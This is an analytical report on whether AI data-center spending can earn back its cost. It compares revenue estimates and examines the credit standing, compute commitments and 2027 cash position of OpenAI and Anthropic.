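Two of the assumptions appear in EconoTimes' *Five Cloud Firms Face a Projected $93.4 Billion Cash Flow Gap* (2026). The first is that half of revenue remains as operating cash flow after running costs. The second is that the return is "unlevered", meaning that it is calculated on the whole investment, before lenders and shareholders divide the proceeds. Under these assumptions, about $1.86 trillion of the yearly revenue would pay running costs, and the same amount would go to the lenders and shareholders who financed the buildings and chips.

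Van Nieuwerburgh's construction costs account for the second half almost exactly. With rising prices, the 183 GW costs about $8.6 trillion, of which $5.9 trillion is for computing equipment and $2.7 trillion is for buildings and power supply. Suppose owners recover this money as a bank recovers a mortgage, through equal yearly payments that return the original sum plus 10 percent interest by the time the asset wears out.

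For equipment that lasts five years, the annual payment is 26.4 cents for each dollar spent, or $1.55 trillion. For buildings that last 20 years, it is 11.7 cents, or $0.32 trillion. The total is $1.87 trillion, and doubling that to cover running costs gives $3.7 trillion. The match suggests that he used similar asset lives.

The same method shows how much the result depends on the chips.

| Life of the computing equipment | Yearly payment to owners, $ trillion | Revenue needed, $ trillion |
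|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| 4 years | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| 5 years | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| 6 years | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 8 years | 1.4 | 2.8 |

The lifespan of the buildings has little effect by comparison. If they last 30 years instead of 20, the required revenue falls by less than $0.1 trillion.

In his October update, Van Nieuwerburgh lowered the requirement slightly, to $3.55 trillion. He assumed that equipment lasts six years, and EconoTimes reports that a three-year life would raise the figure to $5.7 trillion. With a five-year life, the October figure would be about $3.9 trillion, higher than in September. The decrease therefore seems to come entirely from expecting the equipment to last longer.

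Profit margins matter about as much. If only a third of revenue remained after running costs, the October requirement would be $5.38 trillion. Van Nieuwerburgh's September estimates ranged from $2.29 trillion to $6.72 trillion, depending on the margin and return. A 15 percent return with a one-third margin gives about $6.6 trillion by the mortgage method, close to the top of that range.

The $3.7 trillion makes most sense as the amount that final users pay, because the 50 percent margin leaves room for about $10 billion of running costs a year for each gigawatt. Electricity for a gigawatt running all year would cost only $0.7 billion at an assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The rest is far more than a landlord or cloud company needs to keep the machines running, so it must also include the cost of developing and selling AI models. If cloud companies kept three-quarters of their revenue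 after running costs, they would need to collect only about $2.5 trillion from the AI firms and other customers that rent from them.

With the racks that Van Nieuwerburgh describes, 183 GW would power about 77 million GPUs. To reach the total, each GPU would have to bring in about $48,000 a year, or $5.50 an hour running around the clock. If the GPUs were idle half the time, each would have to bring in $11 per hour of use.

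### Whose revenue counts

OpenAI and Anthropic don't have to earn the $3.7 trillion alone. Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell AI services too, and many other companies rent their chips.

Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings, of the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, have compared the hyperscalers' AI revenue with their spending. They counted SpaceX as well as the usual five companies, and Peck reports that they found a gap of nearly $1 trillion since 2024. Their next article, *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* (2026), puts the revenue needed to justify the investment at $13 trillion to $18 trillion over ten years.

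Peck writes that AI revenue would need to triple or quadruple next year "and every year after that for the next decade". Tripling every year for ten years would multiply revenue about 59,000-fold, so the economists probably meant that revenue must triple or quadruple once and then stay at that level. Their ten-year total averages $1.3 trillion to $1.8 trillion a year, three to four times about $450 billion.

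The $450 billion is a rough measure of the hyperscalers' current AI revenue, generously defined. Revenue would have to grow about eightfold from there, or 42 percent a year, to reach $3.7 trillion by 2032. The comparison with OpenAI and Anthropic gives twice that growth rate.

But the broader figure includes money that AI firms pass on to cloud companies. Catalyst's *Follow the Money* traces this money from customers and investors through AI firms to cloud companies and their suppliers. If a user pays an AI firm $1 and the firm pays a cloud company 60 cents of it, adding the two companies' revenue gives $1.60, although the user paid only $1.

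Revenue from final users is therefore probably between $100 billion and $450 billion. It would need to grow by 42 to 83 percent a year.

Some of the benefits of AI won't appear as AI revenue. Meta sells few AI services, but better AI can improve its advertising, and the extra advertising income helps pay for its data centers. The calculation should include that income, but not the savings of AI customers. If a bank pays $30 million for AI and saves $100 million on staff, the AI industry can use only the $30 million to repay its investors.

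PIMCO's *The Economics of AI Scale* considers a case in which AI brings in $20 a month from each of 4.9 billion users, or $1.2 trillion a year, about 4 percent of GDP. If lower labor costs were AI's only benefit, workers' share of national income would have to fall by four percentage points to justify that spending. On the same reasoning, revenue of $3.7 trillion would require about $63 a month from each user and a fall of around nine points in 2032. The shift away from wages could be smaller if AI also led to new products or higher output from the same workers.

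### Other estimates of the revenue needed

The consulting firm Bain has published two of the best-known estimates. In 2025, it said AI companies would need about $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2030 to pay for enough computing power, and that they would fall $800 billion short (Quartz, *The AI boom will require $7 trillion in global investment, Brookfield says*). A year later, it raised its estimate of the revenue needed to $6 trillion a year by 2031 (Open Magazine, *AI Needs $6 Trillion in Annual Revenue by 2031*).

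| Estimate | Date | Revenue needed | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bain, in Quartz | 2025 | $2 trillion a year by 2030 | Computing power to meet AI demand |
| Van Nieuwerburgh, in EconoTimes | September 2026 | $3.7 trillion a year at maturity | US capacity finished by 2032, 10 percent return |
| Van Nieuwerburgh, in EconoTimes | October 2026 | $3.55 trillion a year at maturity | The same, with more capacity and a six-year equipment life |
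| Bernstein and Cummings | September 2026 | $13–18 trillion over ten years | Big-spending hyperscalers' AI infrastructure |
| Several analysts, in Bernstein and Cummings | October 2026 | $2.4–3.0 trillion a year by 2030, on top of existing revenue | Large technology companies' AI spending |
| Bain, in Open Magazine | September 2026 | $6 trillion a year by 2031 | Computing demand for AI |

Bain's latest estimate is the highest partly because it covers the whole world. The National's *AI industry needs to earn $6 trillion by 2031* (2026) reports that Bain expects global spending on AI infrastructure to reach as much as $1.5 trillion a year by 2031. That would be a quarter of $6 trillion in revenue. Whether an industry can keep investing a quarter of its revenue is a separate question from whether it earns its investors 10 percent.

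Within a year, Bain tripled its estimate of the revenue needed, but the revenue it expects has grown much less. In 2025, it expected about $1.2 trillion a year by 2030. Now it expects existing uses of AI to bring in $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion, which leaves at least $4.2 trillion to come from new products and markets such as robotics. In the Bain report, *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI's $6 Trillion Buildout*, Quinn (2026) argues that higher productivity alone won't justify the investment.

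The analysts' estimates in the fifth row come from a comparison that Callum Williams of *The Economist* put together. They are close to one another, and Bernstein and Cummings call this a budding consensus. The agreement makes the arithmetic more credible, but it is little evidence that customers will pay that much, because analysts who start from the same companies' spending plans and assume similar chip lifespans will get similar answers.

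Not all analysts who find a gap expect the investment to fail. According to Peck, Goldman Sachs also found that the hyperscalers' AI revenue was below the break-even level, but it was more hopeful that they would eventually earn a return. Cummings told Peck that AI would probably produce trillions of dollars of profit, but too late to justify the current investment. If chips last five years, their owners may have to pay to replace them before the profits arrive.

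Even if the revenue comes, companies still have to decide how to use it. Mark Zandi of Moody's warns that revenue can't keep paying for both new infrastructure and returns to shareholders (Pringle, 2026, *AI investors face a 'looming math problem,' warns top economist*). Van Nieuwerburgh's revenue requirement covers replacing equipment as it wears out, but not continued expansion.

### Growth in 2026

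AI revenue is growing fast. Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025. By mid-2026, its annualized revenue was $65 billion, 14 times as much, though a recent pace isn't directly comparable to a full year's total. Google's cloud revenue doubled in the third quarter, and Amazon expects its cloud revenue to grow more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028.

Those rates are high enough to meet the broad measure's threshold of 42 percent a year, if the companies can sustain them until 2032. Cloud revenue is imperfect evidence, since it includes ordinary computing and the bills that AI firms pay with investors' money. The same growth rate also gets harder to sustain as revenue rises. At 42 percent, AI revenue would increase by about $190 billion in the first year and by $1.1 trillion in the sixth.

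At least one earlier forecast now looks too cautious. In November 2025, SiliconANGLE's *AI factories face a long payback period but trillions in upside* (2025) predicted just under $2 trillion of total AI revenue by 2030, compared with nearly $4 trillion of capital spending. If the industry's revenue stayed at $450 billion a year, it would pass that revenue total in less than five years. Capital spending is also ahead of the forecast. The hyperscalers will have spent more than $1.2 trillion in 2025 and 2026, although not all of it on AI.

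### The effect of falling prices

Revenue is the number of tasks AI does multiplied by the price of each. If the price of a typical task halves every year, customers must buy about 3.7 times as many tasks each year for revenue to grow 83 percent. If the price falls 90 percent a year, they must buy 18 times as many.

Lower prices per task don't necessarily reduce a data center's revenue. If better software lets each GPU do twice as many tasks at half the price, the GPU still earns $5.50 an hour, provided there are enough customers. Better software can help old chips as well as new ones.

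A new GPU that does the same work for less money pushes down the rent on older ones, while their owners still have to recover the original purchase price. Suppose a chip costs $100, lasts five years and must earn a 10 percent return. If its income stays level, it needs to earn $26 a year after running costs. If its income falls 20 percent a year, it needs to earn $38 in the first year and will earn only $15 in the fifth, so a slow start is hard to make up later.

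Much of today's income also depends on a shortage of computing power. "Today's shortage can support attractive pricing," Van Nieuwerburgh wrote in a passage quoted by EconoTimes, but he added that it can't show what prices will be once the data centers now under construction open.

Competition between AI models could also push prices down. Bernstein and Cummings report that some businesses are cutting their AI spending, and that large companies such as AT&T are moving more of their work to open-source models, which they can use without paying the developer. The economists warn that this could reduce demand for the hyperscalers' computing power as well as for OpenAI's and Anthropic's products. The effect on the hyperscalers is less certain because open-source models also need chips to run on, so a customer who stops paying Anthropic may still rent computing power from Amazon.

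### What the spending implies about expectations

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, ask what companies must believe to spend so much, rather than how much revenue the investment needs. They assume that companies invest until another dollar of equipment would only just pay for itself, with a required return of 15 percent and chips that last four years. These terms are stricter than Van Nieuwerburgh's and, by the mortgage method, would raise his requirement to about $5 trillion.

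In 2022, before the boom, the five hyperscalers invested $155 billion. If that only replaced the quarter of their equipment that wore out each year, they owned about $620 billion of equipment. Wachter and Wachter expect the five to invest $2.45 trillion from 2024 through 2027, including the paper's own estimate of $1.09 trillion for 2027.

In their model, the amount of equipment worth owning rises in proportion to the AI sector's productivity. If productivity rises by a factor *M*, companies expand their equipment from $620 billion to *M* times that amount in the first year, then replace a quarter of the new total in each of the next three years. Total investment over the four years is

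620 × (1.75*M* − 0.75) = 2,452 (in $ billion),

which gives *M* = 2.7. The investment breaks even only if AI has made the sector about 2.7 times as productive. With the newer forecasts of $800 billion for 2026 and $1.2 trillion for 2027, the answer rises to about 2.8.

That productivity gain would increase the sector's output from about $870 billion a year before the boom to $2.34 trillion at the end of 2027. The increase of nearly $1.5 trillion is more than three times the hyperscalers' current AI revenue by the generous measure. The model simplifies the timing, but its result is close to Bernstein and Cummings's estimate that AI revenue needs to triple or quadruple.

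For the years after 2027, Wachter and Wachter assume a 50 percent chance of another 2.7-fold jump in each of 2029 and 2030. They chose 50 percent to represent the greatest possible uncertainty, not based on evidence. By 2030, AI makes up 8 percent of the economy and has added 5 percentage points to GDP growth since the boom began if neither jump happens, or 39 percent and 58 points if both do. Van Nieuwerburgh's 9 percent of GDP is close to the lowest of these outcomes, although he measures revenue and they measure output, including what the sector already produced before the boom.

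Even the lowest outcome is far above what some economists expect. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024, based on which work tasks AI could do, that AI would raise productivity across the economy by only about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. If he is right, companies are investing far too much.

The spending can't settle that disagreement, because Wachter and Wachter start by assuming that it is worthwhile. They acknowledge that the companies could be caught up in a bubble, or could be overbuilding because each hopes to win the same customers. To test the second possibility, they repeated the calculation as if each company expected to be the only survivor. The required productivity gain was still twofold for Amazon and sixfold for Oracle, so rivalry alone doesn't explain the spending. The companies, or the investors funding them, must also expect AI to become much more valuable.

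## How creditworthy are OpenAI and Anthropic as customers?

OpenAI and Anthropic have together promised their suppliers well over $1 trillion, and many loans for new data centers depend on those promises. Van Nieuwerburgh said in March that the two firms had in effect borrowed the credit standing of the hyperscalers they rented from.

By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had signed about $321 billion of leases that had not yet begun, mostly for computing capacity, up from about $50 billion six months earlier (董, 2026, *Anthropic能拿下“股市最大IPO”，却未必能有“债市投资级”*). It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in those six months (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). When Anthropic signs a lease itself, the landlord's lenders depend on Anthropic to pay the rent unless a stronger company guarantees it.

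### The ratings so far

Anthropic has one credit rating, from a smaller agency, the Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA). In June 2026, KBRA rated it BB+, one notch below investment grade. According to EconoTimes' *FT Reports Anthropic's BB+ Rating* (2026), Anthropic gave KBRA its revenue and adjusted operating income but not its free cash flow, so KBRA estimated free cash flow itself and used a risk score instead of a full financial model.

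The three main rating agencies, Moody's, S&P and Fitch, had not rated Anthropic by November 23. At that time, managers of large bond funds expected a rating in the BB range (Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026)). Blackstone, an investment firm that finances Anthropic's chips, once expected an investment-grade rating but later told its investors to expect a lower one, according to EconoTimes' *FT* (2026). OpenAI appears to have no public rating yet. In September, bankers for both firms were pressing for investment-grade ratings (Rao's *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (2026)).

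A credit rating would affect who can lend to Anthropic more than what it pays on its existing $15 billion credit line, led by Morgan Stanley. The interest rate on that line is 0.75 percentage points above the benchmark if Anthropic has an A rating and 1.25 points above it at BBB−, the lowest investment grade. Even if Anthropic borrowed the full amount, the difference would be only $75 million a year. But many insurers and pension funds buy mainly investment-grade bonds, a market of about $8.6 trillion, and Anthropic couldn't borrow most of that money with a BB rating.

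Tony Trzcinka, a bond manager at Impax Asset Management, told reporters that Anthropic's current debts would justify an investment-grade rating. He said the actual rating would depend on how the agencies viewed the company's future payments, short history and circular ties with suppliers.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic went public in November 2026, and its prospectus describes its largest contracts. The table combines details from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, and Zinner (2026), *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. SpaceXAI is SpaceX's AI subsidiary.

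| Supplier | Amount, $ billion | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, cloud services | At least 121.3 | April 2026–July 2033 | If Google seriously breaches the contract |
| SpaceXAI | Up to 120.5 | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least 110.0 | May 2026–April 2036 | If Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least 44.9 | November 2026–June 2033 | If Microsoft breaches the contract, or for capacity it hasn't delivered |
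| Google and others, further Google chips | 125–150 (estimate) | 2028–2031 | Payments depend on delivery and other conditions |

Anthropic's minimum spending commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft total $276.2 billion, which it must pay even if it leaves the computers idle. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference.

The SpaceXAI contract is much less firm than its size suggests. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI delivers all the capacity, in December 2026. But it could leave one of the two agreements by early April 2027 and the other by the end of May, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). If it gave notice as early as possible, it would pay at most about $19 billion from December onward. SpaceXAI can cancel on the same terms, so Anthropic could also lose capacity it still needs.

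Anthropic's commitments total $900.9 billion, of which about $186.2 billion is conditional or can be canceled. The first version of the filing left the total blank, and other counts were lower. The lowest was in Forlini (2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, used an earlier draft to put the possible bill at $750 billion. That draft included more than $160 billion for chips from Broadcom, which helps Google develop its AI chips, and up to $86 billion for the neoclouds Nscale and Lambda.

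Anthropic's $900.9 billion in compute commitments runs to 2045. About $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, and Anthropic expects to pay $451.6 billion by the end of 2030 (EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026)). Craig Manchuck, a bond manager at Osterweis Capital Management, wrongly described the $900 billion as spending over the next two years. If the $451.6 billion includes the $70.7 billion, payments average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 through 2030. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate, so it needs to keep growing quickly to meet those payments.

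### What OpenAI has promised to pay

OpenAI's commitments are harder to check because most public figures come from announcements, which rarely include cancellation terms. Its largest known contract is with Oracle, for about $300 billion over roughly five years. In October 2025, Microsoft announced that OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. A month later, OpenAI agreed to spend $38 billion with Amazon, and it added $100 billion in February 2026. By September 2025, it had also signed contracts worth up to $22.4 billion with CoreWeave.

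These add up to about $710 billion, though OpenAI has already paid some of it and may have renegotiated other parts. Rolfes (2026) uses a total of $1.15 trillion in *OpenAI*, a note from the research firm PitchBook. Totals that high generally include OpenAI's plans to buy chips from Broadcom, Nvidia and AMD, which are less firm than a contract to rent computers.

### How much the suppliers depend on them

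A company's backlog is the revenue it has under contract but hasn't yet earned. The figures below come from different dates, and the older ones may have changed considerably.

| Supplier | Total backlog | Share from the two AI firms | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $638 billion | About half, from OpenAI | July 2026 |
| Microsoft | $625 billion | About 45 percent, from OpenAI | January 2026 |
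| CoreWeave | $55.6 billion | Up to 40 percent, from OpenAI | September 2025 |
| Amazon | $578 billion | About 19 percent from Anthropic, or up to 43 percent with OpenAI | September 2026 |

The Amazon percentages are the full value of the contracts divided by the backlog, without subtracting anything the two firms have already paid. Google's share is unknown. According to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Alphabet's filings refer to its large customer only as "a private company".

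A backlog covers many years, so a customer can make up a large share of a supplier's backlog but a small share of its annual revenue. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's average yearly commitment to each supplier with the supplier's annual revenue. The commitment equaled 1.5 percent of revenue for Amazon, 2.1 percent for Microsoft, 4.1 percent for Alphabet, 39 percent for both Broadcom and Akamai, and 63 percent for SpaceX. Akamai is a cloud and content delivery company to which Anthropic has committed $11.6 billion. Nscale's contract is worth about 23 times its annual revenue each year.

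Amazon could therefore lose Anthropic as a customer and remain very profitable. Nscale's plans would probably collapse.

### Following a missed payment

In the earlier example of an imaginary dollar, the AI firm owes its cloud company 60 cents. The cloud company needs 22 of those cents for running costs and rent, and 30 to recover the cost of its servers.

If the AI firm pays only 30 cents, the cloud company can still cover electricity, staff and rent, with 8 cents left toward the servers. The landlord and its lenders lose nothing. If the cloud company bought the servers with its own money, it earns a poor return on them. If it borrowed the money and owes its own lenders 30 cents, it is 22 cents short.

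If the AI firm pays nothing, the cloud company has to pay the rent with income from its other businesses, which a neocloud may not have. If the cloud company then stops paying rent, the landlord can't pay its lenders, who must turn to a guarantor or sell the building.

The cloud company would also look for another customer, and its chances of finding one would depend on why the first one failed. If OpenAI failed because its users had moved to Anthropic, Anthropic would need more computers and might rent the ones OpenAI had left. If demand for AI had fallen everywhere, other cloud companies would have spare computers too, and rents would drop.

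A slump could hurt even landlords with financially healthy tenants. Van Nieuwerburgh points out that hyperscalers own some data centers and rent others, so when demand falls they may move work out of the rented buildings. Leases delay this, but many buildings could become vacant as the leases expire.

### Oracle and OpenAI

Oracle is the most exposed of the large cloud companies. In July 2026, S&P cut its rating from BBB to BBB−, one notch above junk, and named OpenAI as a key credit risk, according to The Decoder's *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle*. If OpenAI collapsed, Oracle would have huge data centers it couldn't fill. S&P considers Amazon, Google and Microsoft safer because they could use spare capacity for their own work.

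The contract is also shifting Oracle's business toward cloud infrastructure, which brought in 27 percent of its revenue in the financial year that ended in May 2026. S&P expects that share to reach almost 60 percent in the year ending in May 2028 (PPC Land). In 2025, S&P estimated that OpenAI alone could provide more than a third of Oracle's revenue by then.

Oracle's contract with OpenAI helped raise Oracle's share price by 83 percent in the first part of 2025, but Moody's warned that OpenAI might not pay, according to Oninvest's *Oracle's contract with OpenAI has worried Moody's*.

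Credit default swaps work like insurance against a company's failure to pay its debts. In December 2025, five-year swaps on Oracle cost about 1.5 percent of the insured debt per year, the highest price since 2009. If lenders would lose 60 percent of their money in a default, that price implies about a 2.5 percent chance of default each year. The real chance was probably lower, because sellers also charge for bearing the risk and some buyers were using the swaps to bet against AI in general. S&P's downgrade came seven months later, so these prices are only a rough guide to Oracle's credit spread now.

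Investors also seem to see data center landlords as riskier than before, even though their rents may come from long leases. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that shares in data center REITs used to rise or fall about 0.5 percent when the stock market rose or fell 1 percent, but that in recent years they have moved about 1 percent.

### Guarantees from Google and Broadcom

The developer TeraWulf is preparing three data center buildings for Anthropic at a former aluminum smelter in Hawesville, Kentucky. The leases last 20 years and should bring in about $19 billion, or $950 million a year on average. In November 2026, Google agreed to backstop the rent so that TeraWulf could borrow against it.

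Under the agreement, Google can't withdraw its support from a lease during the first six years of coverage while its own AI chips in the building can draw at least half of the power reserved for Anthropic (Brinsa, 2026, *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown*). Google is guaranteeing a building that will probably be full of its own chips, so it has a reason to keep the site running and a possible use for it if Anthropic leaves.

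Broadcom's guarantees are much larger. In a $35 billion deal announced in June 2026, an SPV borrows money to buy chips and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom guarantees most of the debt, but about $4.4 billion of junior debt, which the SPV repays last, depends on Anthropic's own credit. The guaranteed debt pays 5.75 percent and the junior debt about 8.5 percent, according to 许 (2026), in *Anthropic信用评级曝光*.

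The gap of 2.75 percentage points is some of the best evidence of how lenders assess Anthropic's credit. It probably overstates the difference between Anthropic's credit and Broadcom's, though, because junior lenders would demand more interest even if Broadcom were the customer.

In October, Blackstone and three banks announced a similar deal for $63 billion, in which Broadcom again protects the lenders who are repaid first. Broadcom has also agreed to lend Anthropic money, reportedly up to $42 billion, to pay the rent on its chips.

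Suppose Broadcom lends Anthropic $1 billion to pay rent, and the SPV uses all of it to repay debt that Broadcom guarantees. Broadcom then guarantees $1 billion less debt, but Anthropic owes Broadcom $1 billion more. This makes the SPV's lenders safer and leaves Broadcom's total exposure unchanged. If some of the rent goes to interest instead, Broadcom's exposure grows.

### When circular deals add strength

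Anthropic's financing is partly circular because some of its suppliers also invest in it. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic shares under a March 2026 agreement, and Amazon bought about $5 billion under one signed in April.

When a supplier buys shares in a customer, the customer becomes more creditworthy because it never has to repay the money. If the customer fails, the supplier loses its investment and creditors can claim whatever is left. A loan from the supplier also provides cash, but it adds to the customer's debts.

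Google has offered Anthropic up to $20 billion more, but it can defer some of the money if Anthropic misses revenue targets, so the money is hardest to get when sales are weak. Anthropic has historically exceeded those targets. Amazon's offer of up to $15 billion more depends on milestones for computing capacity.

These two offers and Broadcom's reported $42 billion add up to $77 billion, less than a tenth of Anthropic's $900.9 billion of commitments. Suppliers could help Anthropic through a difficult period, but they haven't promised nearly enough to pay its bills for long, so most of the money has to come from customers or other investors.

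A guarantee is most useful when the guarantor would stay financially strong even if AI demand fell. Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising, and $950 million of rent is about half a percent of its yearly operating cash flow. Broadcom offers weaker protection because Anthropic accounts for so much of its business. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom would lose sales just as lenders asked it to honor its guarantees.

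A customer's promise can also improve its supplier's credit. When Moody's gave SpaceX an investment-grade rating in June, it cited computing deals with Anthropic and Google worth a combined $75 billion as evidence of the AI division's potential (Euronews (2026)). Moody's relied mainly on SpaceX's satellite internet business, Starlink, but Anthropic, which has no Moody's rating, still helped SpaceX get one, partly through contracts that either side can soon cancel.

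Amazon values its Anthropic investments at $238.7 billion, more than twice what Anthropic has committed to spend with it. Amazon has put in about $18 billion, so most of that value is a paper gain. Amazon also has some protection that other creditors lack, because it can recover $6.2 billion of older loans to Anthropic by withholding some of the money it owes the company. Cloud marketplaces, where businesses buy Anthropic's models through their cloud providers, brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026)).

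### Fixed bills against fast growth

Critics focus on the mismatch between Anthropic's bills and its income. Kahn (2026) argues in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company's computing contracts last for years, but its customers can leave at any time. If sales slowed, Anthropic would still owe the minimum payments.

The technology writer Ed Zitron goes further in *Concentration Risk* (2026), arguing that demand doesn't justify the spending and that the industry's dependence on a few companies could cause a financial crisis. His sources told him that at most four of the eight buildings at OpenAI's Abilene campus were working in September. That supports his doubts about construction schedules more than his doubts about demand, since OpenAI can't use computers it hasn't received.

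Anthropic's revenue is the best evidence against the critics. It grew 47 percent in the third quarter of 2026, to $17 billion. Computing and infrastructure costs fell from about 200 percent of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55 percent a year later. That trend partly reversed in the third quarter, when those costs grew 77 percent and their share of revenue rose from about 48 percent to 58 percent.

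Anthropic also has a lot of money. It had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit in September, and raised another $119.5 billion in November from its share offering and a private sale. Most of its reported $80.7 billion loss for the first half of 2026 probably came from an accounting charge. Anthropic owes Amazon notes that can be converted into shares, so their value rose with Anthropic's valuation. That added $94.3 billion to Anthropic's costs in the first nine months of the year without using any cash.

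Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile of its growth forecasts, so that it can still pay if sales disappoint. Taken literally, this means there is about a one-in-ten chance that growth falls below the planned level. A shortfall wouldn't necessarily cause a default, because Anthropic could use its savings, sell more shares or renegotiate. But the plan protects lenders only if the forecasts are realistic, and Anthropic has little history to judge them by.

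OpenAI looks less creditworthy than Anthropic, although there is much less public evidence about it. Its Oracle contract averages about $60 billion a year, while its revenue in mid-2026 was running at an annual rate of roughly $35 billion. *An Eye on OpenAI*, a June note by Rolfes (2026), said OpenAI was losing the market for business customers. But investors expected the company to be worth more than $2 trillion when it went public, according to 许. At $2 trillion, selling 5 percent of the company would raise $100 billion, enough to cover the average Oracle bill for about 20 months.

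## Will OpenAI and Anthropic run short of cash in 2027?

Anthropic almost certainly won't run short of cash in 2027, because it has enough to pay that year's bills even if its revenue stops growing now. OpenAI expects to spend about $40 billion more than it takes in that year. It doesn't publish how much cash it has, and it is already trying to raise more.

### Where the 2027 claim comes from

The phrase "cash-flow wall" does not appear in Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft or in the abstract and introduction of his September draft, where he summarizes his findings and outlines the later sections. There is nothing about OpenAI or Anthropic running out of money in 2027 in 许's list of the main points from the podcast interview with Van Nieuwerburgh, or in the Brookings summary of the episode. He may discuss the two firms' cash elsewhere in the September draft, but a 2027 shortage is not one of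 his stated findings.

His finding that capex will exceed operating cash flow in 2026 is about the five hyperscalers, not OpenAI or Anthropic. It is easy to confuse with the 2027 claim, partly because people describe both in similar terms. For example, the blog MatrixTeam AI uses "cash-wall" for a $558 billion gap between big technology companies' capex and the cash they could spend on it in 2026 and 2027. That gap assumes that capex grows 54.5 percent in 2027, and it shrinks to $138 billion if capex doesn't grow.

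The claim that OpenAI will run out of money in 2027 goes back at least to January 2026, when Sebastian Mallaby, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote in the *New York Times* that the company could use up its cash by the middle of 2027, according to *The 2027 Precipice* (2026). He was worried about OpenAI more than the whole industry. The Council's podcast summary, *The AI Bubble + The Productivity Paradox + India’s AI Summit*, describes the risk as "an OpenAI bubble specifically".

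Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI could reportedly run out of cash by mid-2027* cites Mallaby's forecast alongside a 2025 projection that OpenAI would burn $8 billion that year and $40 billion in 2028. OpenAI now expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, so its cash burn is about two years ahead of that projection. It is still in business because investors supplied far more money than the projection required.

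A second version appeared in August 2026, in an essay called "The Teaser Period" by a writer who uses the name Groundbreaker. According to JRT Studio's *Thoughts On The AI Reset Wall*, the essay compares AI firms' computing contracts to 2000s home loans with low "teaser" payments for the first few years. Gradient Flow's *The AI Boom’s Hidden Payment Schedule* summarizes what appears to be the same essay under another title, "Why the AI Boom Is Hitting a Reset Wall". In that summary, OpenAI's cash turns negative in the first quarter of 2027 unless the company raises more money.

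Mallaby and Groundbreaker both attach their dates to OpenAI. Extending the claim to Anthropic needs separate evidence.

### How to test it

A firm's cash at the end of 2027 depends on five amounts:

cash at the start of the year + revenue + committed funding − running costs − compute payments due

If the result is negative, the firm runs out of cash before the year ends. Committed funding is money that someone has already agreed to provide, such as an unused credit line, and excludes a share offering that the firm only hopes to make. Running costs here exclude computing, which is a separate term because so much of it is fixed by contract.

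The annual result can also hide a shortage during the year. Money from a December share offering can't pay a bill due in June.

### The two firms' accounts

Anthropic had to disclose its finances in October 2026, when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to sell shares to the public. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come mostly from newspaper reports on documents it gave to investors. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) brings together the latest reports from The Information and the *Financial Times*.

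| $ billion | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | 4.6 | Nearly 13 |
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | 17.0 | 10.0 |
| Operating loss, third quarter, including stock pay | 0.6 | 13.5 |
| Cash flow | +3.9 (first half of 2026) | −45 (all of 2026, expected) |
| Cash and short-term investments | About 131 (September 2026) | No current figure |
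| Unused credit line | 15 | No current figure |
| New funding | 119.5 raised in November | 20 sought, round still open |
| Compute payments due in 2027 | About 82 (estimate) | No official figure |
| Revenue forecast for 2027 | None published | 105 |
| Cash flow forecast for 2027 | None published | −40 |

The figure for Anthropic's second-quarter revenue comes from The Signal (2026), a newsletter, and the figure for its cash flow comes from Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion before its share offering and still had $131 billion. The $131 billion matches the $146.6 billion of cash, investments and credit that Anthropic reported for September, minus its $15 billion credit line. Anthropic had therefore used about $10 billion of investors' money in its whole history, less than a quarter of what OpenAI expects to burn in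 2026.

Anthropic's small operating loss of $0.6 billion includes stock pay, which uses no cash. Mowshowitz cites an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent for the third quarter, or a profit of about $1.9 billion. The $2.4 billion difference between the two results is probably mostly stock pay.

OpenAI's loss is much larger on either measure. Excluding stock pay, it rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). 金融界 warns that an operating loss isn't the same as cash going out, but the two are close for OpenAI. Losses at that rate would total about $42 billion a year, and the company expects to burn $45 billion.

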